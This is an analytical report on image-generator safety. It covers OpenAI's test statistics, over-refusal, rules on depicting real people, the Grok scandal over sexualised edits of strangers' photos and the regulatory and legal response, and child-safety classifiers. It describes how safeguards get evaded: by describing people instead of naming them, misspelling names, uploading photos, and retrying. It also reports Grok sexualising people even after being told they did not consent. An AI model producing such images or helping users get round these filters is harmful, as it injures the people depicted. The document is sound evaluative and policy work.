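| Sexual | 193 | 172 | 1 | 4 |
| Extremism | 39 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 265 | 59 | 3 | 4 |
| Political | 282 | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| Abuse | 118 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 245 | 25 | 7 | 6 |

The overall rate of 1.09% combines very different results for sexual content and wrongdoing. Sunburst made a safe picture for only about 10% of the sexual prompts, so safety depended almost entirely on the filters, which missed 1 of 173 violating images. For wrongdoing, Sunburst made a safe picture 87% of the time, but the filters missed 7 of the 32 violating images, or 22%. With so few images, the true share could be from about 11% to 39%, which is still far worse than for sexual content. A filter can usually detect nudity in the picture,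 but to recognise dangerous instructions it has to read the text in the image, follow the diagram, and roughly assess whether the method would work.

The zero for extremism, which looks like the best result in the card, is weak evidence because it comes from only 39 prompts. If the system really failed on 9% of such prompts, the probability of 39 in a row without a failure would be 0.91³⁹, or about 2.5%, which is the conventional cut-off at one end of a 95% confidence interval. The test is therefore consistent with any failure rate from zero to about 9%. A true rate of 5% would produce no failures about one time in seven. To bring the upper limit below 1% by the same standard, OpenAI would need around 370 extremism prompts without a failure. It acknowledges that the varying sample sizes affect the precision of its results.

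OpenAI compared models using a two-sided exact McNemar test, which is designed for two systems given the same prompts. The test ignores prompts on which both models did the same thing and counts those on which only the old model or only the new one failed. If the models are equally safe, each of these failures is equally likely to come from either model. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the real one. OpenAI marks results with a p-value below 0.05.

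On the sexual prompts, Images 2.0 apparently failed four times and Sunburst once. The comparison most favours Sunburst if its one failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed. The models then differ on three prompts, and Images 2.0 failed all three. Three coins land on the same side one time in four, so the p-value is 0.25. If Sunburst instead failed on a prompt that Images 2.0 handled safely, the models differ on five prompts, split four to one, and the p-value is 0.375. Neither p-value is near 0.05, so the drop from four failures to one is not statistically significant.

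Sunburst couldn't have shown a statistically significant improvement on the sexual prompts even with a perfect score. The chance of five fair coins all landing on the same side is 0.0625, and for six coins it is 0.031, so the old model must fail at least six times before any improvement can fall below the usual 0.05 threshold. In the table above, Images 2.0 failed that often only for wrongdoing. OpenAI's statement that no difference in violating images shown was significant is therefore almost inevitable for most policy areas, and it is weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

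The same goes for its reassurance that "minor regressions are not statistically significant". Sunburst apparently failed seven times on wrongdoing and Flare eight, compared with six for Images 2.0. Those differences could easily be noise, but a test this small could also miss a real decline, and wrongdoing is already where the filters look weakest.

The significant differences all concern how often the models made safe pictures or had their output blocked. OpenAI made 60 comparisons and didn't adjust for the number, so about three would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even if nothing had changed, and twelve passed. These twelve come in six pairs, because a model that makes more safe pictures has fewer for the filters to block. Chance could explain one or two of the pairs but seems unlikely to explain all six, so the evidence that the 2.5 models draw fewer forbidden images is better than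 the evidence that fewer reach the user.

If the overall failure counts really were 51 for Images 2.0 and 34 for Sunburst, the two models must have had few failures in common, about nine at most. If Sunburst had failed only on prompts that the older model also failed on, the difference of 17 would have been highly significant, but OpenAI found no significant difference. Sunburst may have different weak points, or whether a given prompt gets through may be largely luck, in which case a determined user can try again. At a 1% chance per attempt, about 70 attempts would give even odds of at least one success, unless account review stopped the user first.

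### From a test rate to a weekly total

Sunburst's 1.09% rate can't be applied to everyday use, because people rarely write prompts like the ones in the test. In September 2026 OpenAI said that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. Multiplying that figure by 1.09% gives about 33 million, but this is not a valid estimate of how many violating images people make each week.

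A better estimate requires knowing what share of real requests resemble the adversarial test prompts. If the share is 1 in 1,000, each request produces one image, and all requests go to Sunburst, then 3 million of the 3 billion images generated each week would come from such requests. At a rate of 1.09%, about 33,000 of those would be violating images. The weekly total would be about 330,000 if the share were 1 in 100, and about 330 if it were 1 in 100,000.

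The weekly total depends mostly on the share of requests that are adversarial, which OpenAI doesn't publish. Plausible guesses at that share change the total by a factor of a thousand. The other uncertainties are much smaller. Sampling error in a test of about 3,000 prompts would put the failure rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.5%, which changes the total by a factor of two at most. Using the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in November adds a third.

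Even a good estimate of that share might not reflect how often real attackers succeed, since they don't stick to the fixed set of prompts that OpenAI used. People who want forbidden images tell each other which prompts work, so theirs may succeed more often than the ones in the test.

OpenAI could avoid most of these assumptions by grading a random sample of the images that users receive. The sample would have to be large, because if 1 image in 100,000 breaks the policy, a million images would contain only about ten violations. But OpenAI handles more than half a billion images a day and says it has expanded its monitoring of the live product, so it may already have such an estimate.

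### The missing refusals

A developer can reduce almost any of the failure rates in this section by making its filters stricter. The 4o results showed how many acceptable requests stricter filters can refuse. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no over-refusal figure, so a reader can't tell whether Sunburst's lower rate of violating images came from more accurate filters or just stricter ones.

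OpenAI could have supplied part of the missing information from data it already had. The Images 2.0 test produced 2,427 standard-mode images that the grader labeled acceptable, and the share of these that the filters flagged is the false-alarm rate on difficult prompts. Measuring the rate most users experience would still require testing ordinary prompts.

With all safeguards on, the 4o system wrongly refused 0.7% of permitted requests in the realistic set. If that rate applied to 3 billion requests a week, it would mean 21 million wrong refusals. The everyday rate is probably lower, since OpenAI drew those prompts from sensitive categories. The filters have also changed since 2025, and nobody outside the company can say how far the current everyday rate is from 0.7%.

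Outsiders also have trouble counting refusals. In *API Issue*, the forum complaint about the goth aerobics instructors, the developer requested six images and received only an error message. The developer added that in other cases the system returns fewer images than requested without giving a reason. This is one user's account, but if it is accurate, a tester who counts only error messages will underestimate how often the filters block images.

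The API, which other companies' software uses, may also be stricter than ChatGPT, as that developer complained. An independent comparison of several generators would therefore have to specify which route it used for each, and use the same attacks and the same grader throughout. It would also have to choose a policy, because companies permit different things. Under a single standard, a generator might fail for drawing a picture that its developer deliberately allows, while under each company's own rules, the generator with the loosest policy would have an advantage. The comparison should also report rewritten requests separately from blocked ones, because a single safe-output score would count a harmless substitute picture and an error message as the same result.

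Readers also can't use OpenAI's September results to judge its current product, Images 2.6, which launched later. Images 2.6 can turn pictures into short GIF animations, and a sequence of frames may be abusive even when each frame looks harmless. To judge whether the filters have improved since Images 2.5, readers would need results for both products on the same prompts, with the same grader, and an over-refusal figure for each.

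## Rules on depicting real people

The rules that filters enforce on depicting real people are hard to write because the same face can appear in a school history project, a political cartoon, a forged news photograph or a sexual image. OpenAI has reversed its main rule on public figures once. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let people use its Grok chatbot to edit strangers' photographs, and researchers estimate that Grok posted millions of sexualised images within two weeks.

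### What the developer has to decide

Developers usually treat public figures and private people differently, because strangers often have good reasons to depict a public figure but seldom have any to depict a private person. The line is blurry, though, because some people who are public in some sense, such as a village councillor or a teenager whose video went viral last week, have no staff to handle publicity.

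The developer also has to decide whether uploaded photographs need stricter rules than text prompts, because it usually can't tell whether the uploader is the person in the photograph. Forbidding all edits of real people would avoid this problem, but it would also rule out the holiday pictures and headshots that many customers want.

An image's realism mainly affects whether it deceives people. Viewers take a drawing of a senator accepting a bribe as the artist's opinion, but a photorealistic image of the same scene may persuade them that it happened. Humiliation depends less on realism. A naked cartoon of a classmate can do a lot of harm even though nobody mistakes it for a photograph, so a rule that permits all drawings addresses deception but not humiliation.

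Finally, some uses should be prohibited no matter who is in the picture. For real people, such a rule has to cover the change as well as the finished image. Suppose one user uploads a photo of a woman in a bikini on a beach and asks for a bluer sky, while another uploads a photo of a woman at her desk and asks for a bikini. An output filter may allow both results. But the second user has sexualised somebody's photograph, and a policy that only lists forbidden content, such as nudity, will miss this. To catch it, the system has to compare the upload with the request, as OpenAI's combined check in Images 2.5 is meant to do. The drawback is that blocking such edits also affects people who want to see how they would look in a swimsuit before buying it.

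### Two policies on public figures

For the DALL·E models, OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures. When it launched 4o image generation in March 2025, OpenAI dropped that rule for adults and instead applied the safeguards it used for edits to photographs of people. Users could ask for a politician or an actor by name, provided that the picture didn't break rules on areas such as violence, hateful imagery, erotic content and illicit instructions. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Adult public figures could opt out of being depicted.

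The old rule is easy to test. If a recognisable public figure appears, the system has failed, and the grader doesn't need to work out what the picture means. The rule also protects people who have never heard of the product. That protection matters quite a lot during an election campaign, when a forged photograph can spread faster than a correction.

But it also blocks much ordinary speech. A teacher can't illustrate a lesson on the Yalta conference, and a satirist can't draw the prime minister as a toddler. OpenAI cited educational, historical, satirical and political speech as its reasons for the change. These are good reasons, particularly for allowing pictures of the dead and pictures that are obviously drawings.

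A deceptive picture may contain nothing that the 4o rule forbids. A realistic picture of a candidate walking into an addiction clinic is neither violent nor sexual, and it would be harmless on a novel's cover, but it could end a career if passed off as a news photograph. OpenAI's 2025 list of content rules for public figures doesn't mention deception by name. Its September 2026 card for Images 2.5 is more explicit that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people violate the company's usage policies. Enforcing this requires judging whether a picture would mislead someone, which is much harder than recognising a face.

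A developer could instead allow living public figures in drawings and block photorealistic pictures of them in invented events. This would keep most cartoons and stop most forgeries. It would also block some harmless jokes, such as a photorealistic picture of a prime minister riding a dinosaur, which nobody would believe. That seems acceptable for living politicians, at least near an election, but the older, broader ban is difficult to defend for historical figures.

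### Testing the opt-out

OpenAI's opt-out requires the person depicted to act first. They have to know that the generator exists, learn that they can object, and contact the company, presumably with proof of identity. They would have to repeat this with every other developer that offers an opt-out. A film star's agent can handle this, but a local councillor probably won't think of it until a fake has appeared. In the 4o report, OpenAI offers the opt-out only to public figures, so a private person whose neighbour has uploaded a photograph of them has no equivalent option.

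Evidence from websites that host sexual deepfakes suggests that the people targeted have to do much of the work of protecting themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 of these and similar sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Some of those links are weak, such as search results for pages that no longer work. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 had their name and biography or portrait on a page that linked to AI tools for making such images.

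Shultz and colleagues criticise EU rules for relying on victims to find and report images of themselves, since few politicians would search 200 websites for their own name. An opt-out works before the harm occurs, but it also relies on the person to act.

OpenAI doesn't describe in the 4o report how it enforces these rules. The easy method is to block the person's name, but users can get around that by describing the person ("the president who resigned over Watergate"), misspelling the name, or uploading a photograph.

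A stronger method is to compare every generated face with reference photographs of the people who have opted out. False matches become more common as the list grows. Suppose 5,000 people have opted out, and the system wrongly matches an unrelated face once in every million comparisons. Each new face goes through 5,000 comparisons, so about 0.5% of faces would produce a false match. If half of the 4 billion images that people make each week contained one face, the system would wrongly block around 10 million images a week. The developer could reduce this number by running the comparison only when the request seems to concern a real person, but the system might then miss disguised requests. The developer would also have to store face data on the people who opted out.

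The opt-out also conflicts with one of OpenAI's reasons for the new policy, the value of satire, because the people satirists most want to draw are the ones with staff to file the form. OpenAI's wording covers any depiction, so a minister could use the opt-out to stop cartoons as well as forgeries. It would be better to let politicians opt out of photorealistic images only, and to let private people opt out of any depiction.

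### Living artists' styles

OpenAI protects living artists by default, whereas living politicians have to request protection. The 4o model could imitate the look of some artists' work when given their names, which worried people in the creative professions. OpenAI made the model refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, and called this a conservative choice while it learned how artists used the tool.

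The difference is defensible. People need to be able to depict politicians to criticise them, but they can usually illustrate an idea without imitating a particular painter's style. Artists may also lose commissions if customers can request imitations of their work by name.

The refusal probably works best against requests that simply name the artist. A user can instead describe the artist's palette, brushwork and usual subjects, or upload one of the artist's pictures and ask for another like it. OpenAI's stated rule also leaves out artists who have died, whose families may still depend on their work. OpenAI published no failure rate for this refusal, so readers can't tell how often requests succeed, with or without the artist's name.

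### Missing measurements

OpenAI hasn't published a separate failure rate for images of real people. In its results for Images 2.5, it groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to break the safeguards, and image-based requests under "other". Sunburst, the slower of the two Images 2.5 models, showed users a violating image on 1.64% of the prompts in this category. The rate was 1.53% for Flare, the faster model, and 2.08% for Images 2.0.

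The percentages fit a total of about 913 prompts, with 15 failures for Sunburst, which is more than in any other category. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those prompts concerned real people, so the failure rate for real people can't be calculated from the published figure. It could be zero, if all the failures came from religious satire, or 30%, if 50 prompts concerned real people and all 15 failures were among them.

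Some tests involving real people may also be in other categories. A nude edit of a coworker could count as sexual content, a forged photograph of a candidate as political, and a degrading picture of a classmate as abuse. Similarly, OpenAI describes extra safeguards against non-consensual intimate images and other sexual deepfakes, but its 4o scores cover erotic content in general, where the person shown may be invented. Measuring how well these products protect real people would require separate results for sexual, deceptive and degrading images of them, with uploads kept apart from text prompts.

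Even that table would miss bullying that, as OpenAI admits, only the target would recognise. For example, a man might send a colleague a cheerful picture of her holding a glass of wine, knowing that she has just left rehab. No grader would mark it as a violation, so it wouldn't count towards the failure rate. OpenAI's reporting form is probably the best available check for this kind of abuse, but it helps only if the target knows which product made the picture, and the number of reports will always understate the number of cases.

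### How Grok edited strangers' photographs

Grok made it easy to edit other people's photographs, and its safeguards didn't work. Its developer, xAI, had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material in August 2025, according to TechSpot. In late December, users of the social network X began replying to other people's photographs with instructions to Grok's account there, such as to put the woman in a bikini. The account posted the edited picture publicly in the same thread.

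Grok's public replies on X made the abuse worse than it would have been in a private chat. Someone who makes a sexual picture of a coworker in a private tool has to share it before anyone else sees it, but Grok put the image under the pictured woman's post, where she and her followers could see it.

AI Forensics, an organisation that studies online platforms, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that about 95% were replies, and that 97.5% of the people who called on Grok in a reply did so under somebody else's post. These figures cover questions as well as image requests, which made up at least a quarter of the total. The image requests often contained the words "her", "remove" and "bikini". Some teenagers posted photographs of themselves with a harmless request, and men then added sexual or degrading requests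 underneath.

Most of the people affected do not seem to have been famous. Bouchaud found a public figure in only 6% of the images. The exact share of private people is uncertain, because the Gemini model that labelled the images can only identify people it knows and some of the remaining images showed nobody. Still, a ban on public figures like the one for DALL·E 3 would not have blocked most of these images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* does name Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, among the people in a separate sample.

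### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew that sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X from December 29 to January 8, and used AI to help sort it. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Applied to the full total, that share gives about 3 million sexualised images.

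The New York Times (2026) made its own, deliberately cautious estimate of only the sexualised images of women. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh had already counted the images that the Grok account posted in one 24-hour period in early January (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
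| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of images, about 3.0 million |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of posts, 1.8 million |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

Converted to hourly rates, the CCDH, Times and Oh estimates are within a factor of two of one another. The CCDH figure averages about 11,400 images an hour over the period it covers, and the Times figure about 8,300. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Images of these women made up roughly 43% of the sample, close to the Times's 41%.

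Sampling error is a minor concern if CCDH chose its 20,000 images at random, because the 95% margin of error on its estimate of 3 million would be only about 30,000. Mistakes by the AI labeller could matter far more, because a model that over-labels pictures as sexualised will do so across the whole sample. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. A check of that size could be off by about ten percentage points, but it is enough to support the claim that around half the pictures showed people in very little clothing.

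The largest uncertainty is consent. CCDH didn't look at the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had agreed, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The estimated three million sexualised images may therefore include models promoting their own work, people editing themselves, and invented characters, so it isn't fair to describe them all as non-consensual. But even if only one in ten was an edit of a real person who hadn't agreed, Grok would have made about 300,000 such edits in 11 days.

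The count for children is also an extrapolation. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children and scaled this up to 23,338. With so few images, random variation alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. CCDH's figures don't support the claim in some later accounts that there were at least 23,000 illegal images, because "sexualised" and "likely a child" are a researcher's labels and the legal definition of CSAM differs between countries.

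Removal was also slow. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible on January 15. Engadget reports that, according to CCDH, some images remained available at their direct URLs even after X had removed the posts.

### The restrictions of January 2026

X initially said that users were responsible. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Punishing users can deter some of them, but the tool can still make illegal images.

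On January 9 X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. Fewer people could then make the pictures, and those who could were easier to identify, but subscribers could still do so. On January 14 the company announced a technical block to stop the Grok account from putting real people into bikinis and other revealing clothes, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The block applied to paying users too.

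The company also announced that it would block such images in places where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Because the block depends on the user's location, it won't stop a man in a country that allows these images from editing a photograph of a woman in a country that bans them.

The measures on X had a large effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in its first sample to below 10% by January 13–14. Because the later measurement overlaps with the January 14 announcement, it can't separate the effect of the new block from that of the paywall or of changes the company had made quietly. The fall suggests that xAI could have prevented most of these images before launch, because it achieved this reduction within about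 two weeks once regulators and newspapers were watching.

The fix did not reach every version of Grok. AI Forensics found that people could still use Grok's own website and app to make much more explicit pictures than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The company's statement had referred only to "the Grok account", which is the version on X. A developer that offers one model through several products needs to test the safeguards in each of them.

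Reuters reporters tried Grok again in early February, and it continued to produce sexualised images of people even when warned that the subjects did not consent, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). This failure is serious because filters usually have to infer whether subjects consent, but here the reporters had stated that they did not. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

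### The regulators' investigations

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining X's duties under the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, reduce the chance that users encounter it, and take it down quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

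The Act covers Grok on X much better than it covers Grok's own app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it doesn't search the internet, doesn't let users share content with each other and can't produce pornography. If it can produce pornography, it needs age checks, but Ofcom still can't investigate illegal images created in a private exchange with the chatbot. Ofcom therefore couldn't act against the standalone Grok service for making such images, even though AI Forensics had found the more explicit pictures there. UK criminal law does apply to individual users. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence, and creating or requesting one became an offence on February 6.

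Ofcom also tested the product itself. In February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. This could produce better evidence than counts of public posts, because the researchers know what they asked for and what they received.

The case was still open at Ofcom's last update, on October 14. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator found some pornography on X accessible to accounts whose users hadn't proved their age, and that X fixed this when told. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from legal pornography, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not announced a provisional decision against X, which it must do before imposing any fine, and it promised another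 update before the end of the year.

On February 3, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation, which extends beyond X to xAI. The regulator is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully to develop and run Grok, and whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful images of real people.

The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentioned or assessed Grok. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

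X could argue that Grok was a separate service because another company developed it. Vergnolle replies that the version of Grok on X was either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in both cases. Vergnolle's is the stronger reading, at least for an account that publishes pictures directly into X's threads. More generally, a company that assesses its own risks can miss the biggest one by deciding that a product is out of scope, even if its report is otherwise careful.

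Vergnolle also cites a newspaper report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, xAI had almost nobody to do the testing that might have found the problem. The Commission's case was still pending on December 3, the same week a separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

### Jess Asato's lawsuit

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, criticised deepfake pornography online in January. Somebody then used Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini. On June 3 she sued xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). She wants damages and a precedent that developers can be liable for how they design their systems. She argues that xAI's later restrictions don't settle the matter, just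 as recalling a faulty car doesn't undo the injuries it caused.

By July the UK MP had also asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her claim includes a video that she says showed her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault".

The company, which has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, filed its defence on October 29. According to Claims Journal, the company says it removed the video and other images that broke its terms. It argues that reasonable people would see the remaining pictures as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", and that Asato therefore had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it argues, among other things, that it "did not determine the content of the relevant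 users' prompts".

The first argument treats deception as the only harm. It has some force for a cartoon that puts a politician in an absurd situation, where a broad privacy right could threaten satire. It is weak for sexual images, because people look at them for the body on display and may not care whether the scene happened. Asato's complaint is that someone had "digitally stripped" her, and that complaint doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture. If the court accepted the argument in full, a developer might be able to defend a humiliating image on the grounds that it was labeled as AI-made.

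The second argument depends on how Grok handled the requests. According to Asato's account of its defence, the company has admitted that it rewrote users' prompts to add graphic details, took images from across the internet, and published the results from an account it controlled. If the rewriting happened as she describes, the company helped to decide what the pictures would show, even though users started the process. Developers design prompt rewriting, which can make a request safer, as in OpenAI's thinking mode, but can evidently also make it worse.

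In another case, the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over explicit images, alleging that one showed her as a minor. In July, xAI sued a man in the United States, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. That suit fits the company's earlier position that users should bear the consequences.

The High Court had not ruled on Asato's claim when the defence became public in November, and SpaceXSI denies that she is entitled to an order. If she gets one, the company will in effect have to run an opt-out for a single person. A block on her name would be simple to build, but users could easily evade it. To stop users from sexualising uploaded photographs of her, Grok would have to recognise her face or refuse to sexualise photographs of anyone.

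## Safeguards for children

Developers have to work out whether a picture shows a child and whether it sexualises them. Consent, the hardest question in the rules on adults, doesn't arise because a child can't consent to sexual images. Developers can do much less testing than usual, since possessing such images of children is a crime in most of the world.

### Known images, new images and ordinary photographs

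Hash matching finds copies of images already identified as CSAM. The software reduces each upload to a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known material. Resizing or compressing an image barely changes its hash, so small changes like these don't prevent a match. A developer needs both matching software, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list to match against, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that some services supply only one of the two. Lists come from bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of this material.

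A match with a listed image is strong evidence, because a person has already checked the original. But every image a generator produces is new, so it isn't on any list when it is made.

To catch new material, the developer needs a classifier that estimates whether an image shows abuse. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build one. Some vendors train on confirmed CSAM. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids training on illegal images but can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. Vendors also have to avoid building up their own collection of CSAM. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a service that converts each file into a list of numbers, deletes the file, and classifies the numbers.

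Neither tool helps with a school photograph, because it doesn't match any list or show abuse. If a user uploads one and asks for a change, the system must first recognise that it shows a child. OpenAI built a separate "photorealistic-person classifier" for this, based on one it had made for its video generator, Sora.

For 4o image generation, OpenAI checked uploads against known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) using Safer, a product of the child-safety organisation Thorn. It also ran Thorn's classifier for new CSAM on both uploads and generated images. Another classifier checked generated images for sexual content involving minors. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes a similar combination of hash lists and a CSAM classifier.

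Scanning uploads matters even when the user isn't asking for an image. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some people upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of it or include it in a role-play.

### Reports and bans

OpenAI says it reports every instance of CSAM to NCMEC, including uploads and requests, and immediately bans the account. Its investigators send NCMEC a further report when they find signs of continuing abuse, and they watch for banned users who open new accounts. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI tells that company, gives it a chance to ban the person, and bans the company if the pattern persists. This works better if the app sends OpenAI a stable identifier for each user, which OpenAI recommends but many small developers may not have considered.

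ChatGPT's 24-hour account pauses, which look more lenient than these immediate bans, seem to apply to attempts to find abusive material but not to attempts to upload or generate it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and keeps specialist support available during the pause.

Even an accurate classifier can lead to many wrong reports, each accusing an innocent person of a grave crime. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive uploads and wrongly flags one harmless upload in 10,000. If one upload in 100,000 is abusive, then out of 10 million uploads it would flag 90 of the 100 abusive ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. A developer that automatically reported every flagged upload would mostly be reporting innocent people.

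People have to look at the flagged images, which can harm their mental health. OpenAI says that trained staff review content only after a classifier has flagged it. ROOST makes free safety software, including a review tool called Coop. According to its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations that want free tools for detecting new CSAM have to show that they can review what the tools flag and report it to NCMEC.

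The number of reports a company files is a poor guide to how much abuse happens on its service, because a company with a high count may be looking harder for it. ROOST points out that a few companies file the vast majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers under-report or file none.

### The classifier that looks for children

OpenAI tested the photorealistic-person classifier on close to 4,000 images. About half were photorealistic pictures of people, and the rest were non-photorealistic, such as drawings. The classifier labels each image as photorealistic child, photorealistic adult, or no photorealistic person.

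| What the image shows | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A recall of 0.97 means that the classifier recognised about 1,080 of the 1,113 children and missed about 33. Those 1,080 were 80% of the images it labelled as children, so it must have applied that label to about 1,350 images, about 270 of them wrongly.

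Most of the 270 false alarms were images of adults. The classifier failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. It missed only about 20 people of any age, so it could have labelled at most about 20 of these adults "no photorealistic person". It must have labelled the other 186 or more, roughly one adult in five, as children. The remaining false alarms, perhaps 65 to 85, were drawings and the like.

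OpenAI deliberately chose this balance by tuning the classifier to treat borderline cases as children. Mistaking a child for an adult removes a protection against abuse, which is worse than blocking an adult's edit to a holiday picture, so 270 wrong refusals for 33 misses seems a reasonable trade. But the wrong refusals will repeatedly affect the same group, adults who look young.

The share of mistaken blocks could be much higher in everyday use, because the test contained more children than adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 uploaded photographs of people show a child. At the test's error rates, the classifier would block 97 of those and about 190 of the 900 photographs of adults, so around two-thirds of the blocks would be mistakes. The real share may be lower if OpenAI chose young-looking adults to make the test difficult, but OpenAI doesn't say how it chose them.

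OpenAI also doesn't break the 33 misses down by age. Most were probably older teenagers, since a 17-year-old can look like a 19-year-old. If a third of the children in the test were aged 15 to 17 and all the misses were among them, recall for that group would be 91%. A later filter would also be most likely to mistake these children for adults, so the other safeguards may not make up for the misses.

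### The rule on editing photographs of children

When 4o image generation launched in March 2025, the classifier was used to enforce a ban on any edits to uploaded photorealistic images of children. Users could still request a photorealistic image of a child through a text prompt, provided that the image followed OpenAI's other policies.

The rule also blocks harmless edits, such as a father removing a stranger from the background of a beach photograph. It covers most family pictures, because the classifier returns "child" for any image that shows both a child and an adult. The advantage is that the system never has to judge what the user intends. Grok lacked a working barrier of this kind, and users misused it to alter photographs that teenagers had posted of themselves.

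OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider whether it could safely allow such edits later. It is unclear whether it has done so. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 nor its September card for Images 2.5 repeats or withdraws the rule. In both, OpenAI mentions "multiple evaluation stacks" for higher-risk categories around minors, but gives no results from them and no separate score for child safety.

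A parent can lawfully check the rule against editing photographs of children by uploading a photograph of their own child and asking for a bluer sky. One successful edit might only mean that the classifier missed the child, which happened about 3% of the time in OpenAI's test. If the system edits photographs of five different children, the rule has almost certainly been removed or has stopped working.

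An underrated advantage of a blanket ban on editing images of children is that testers can check it with innocent requests. A rule that allows innocent edits and forbids sexual ones suits families better, but testing it directly would require someone to ask for a sexual image of a child.

Children also use these products themselves. Under its 2025 safeguards, OpenAI gave users it believed to be under 18 extra protection against material on self-harm and extremism, and barred children under 13. It published no figures on how often it judged users' ages correctly.

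### Testing without making the material

A red-teamer who got an image generator to produce a sexual image of a child would have helped make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI says that US law forbids red-teaming AI models with CSAM, "even simulated", and that this makes its safeguards harder to validate.

Developers can test some of the parts separately. OpenAI could measure its photorealistic-person classifier on thousands of images because ordinary pictures of children are legal, and a developer can measure a filter for sexual content on images of adults. But two filters that each work alone may still fail on a picture that needs both. Similarly, if a generator can draw sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, its developer should assume that it may be able to combine them, even if nobody has tried.

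Training data matters more for child safety than for other risks. OpenAI says it removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its training data and reports what it confirms. Removing CSAM may not be enough if the model can still generate it by combining what it learned from legal images, so developers also have a reason to remove adult sexual material. For Images 2.5, OpenAI says it used classifiers to "prevent or reduce" explicit content, so it is unclear how much remained.

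Developers can also disconnect the image generator and test only whether the chat model and prompt filter refuse a request. This produces no images, but developers should still have a lawyer approve the exercise. The test measures the refusal rate but not how well the output filter works, and that filter has to catch whatever the text checks miss.

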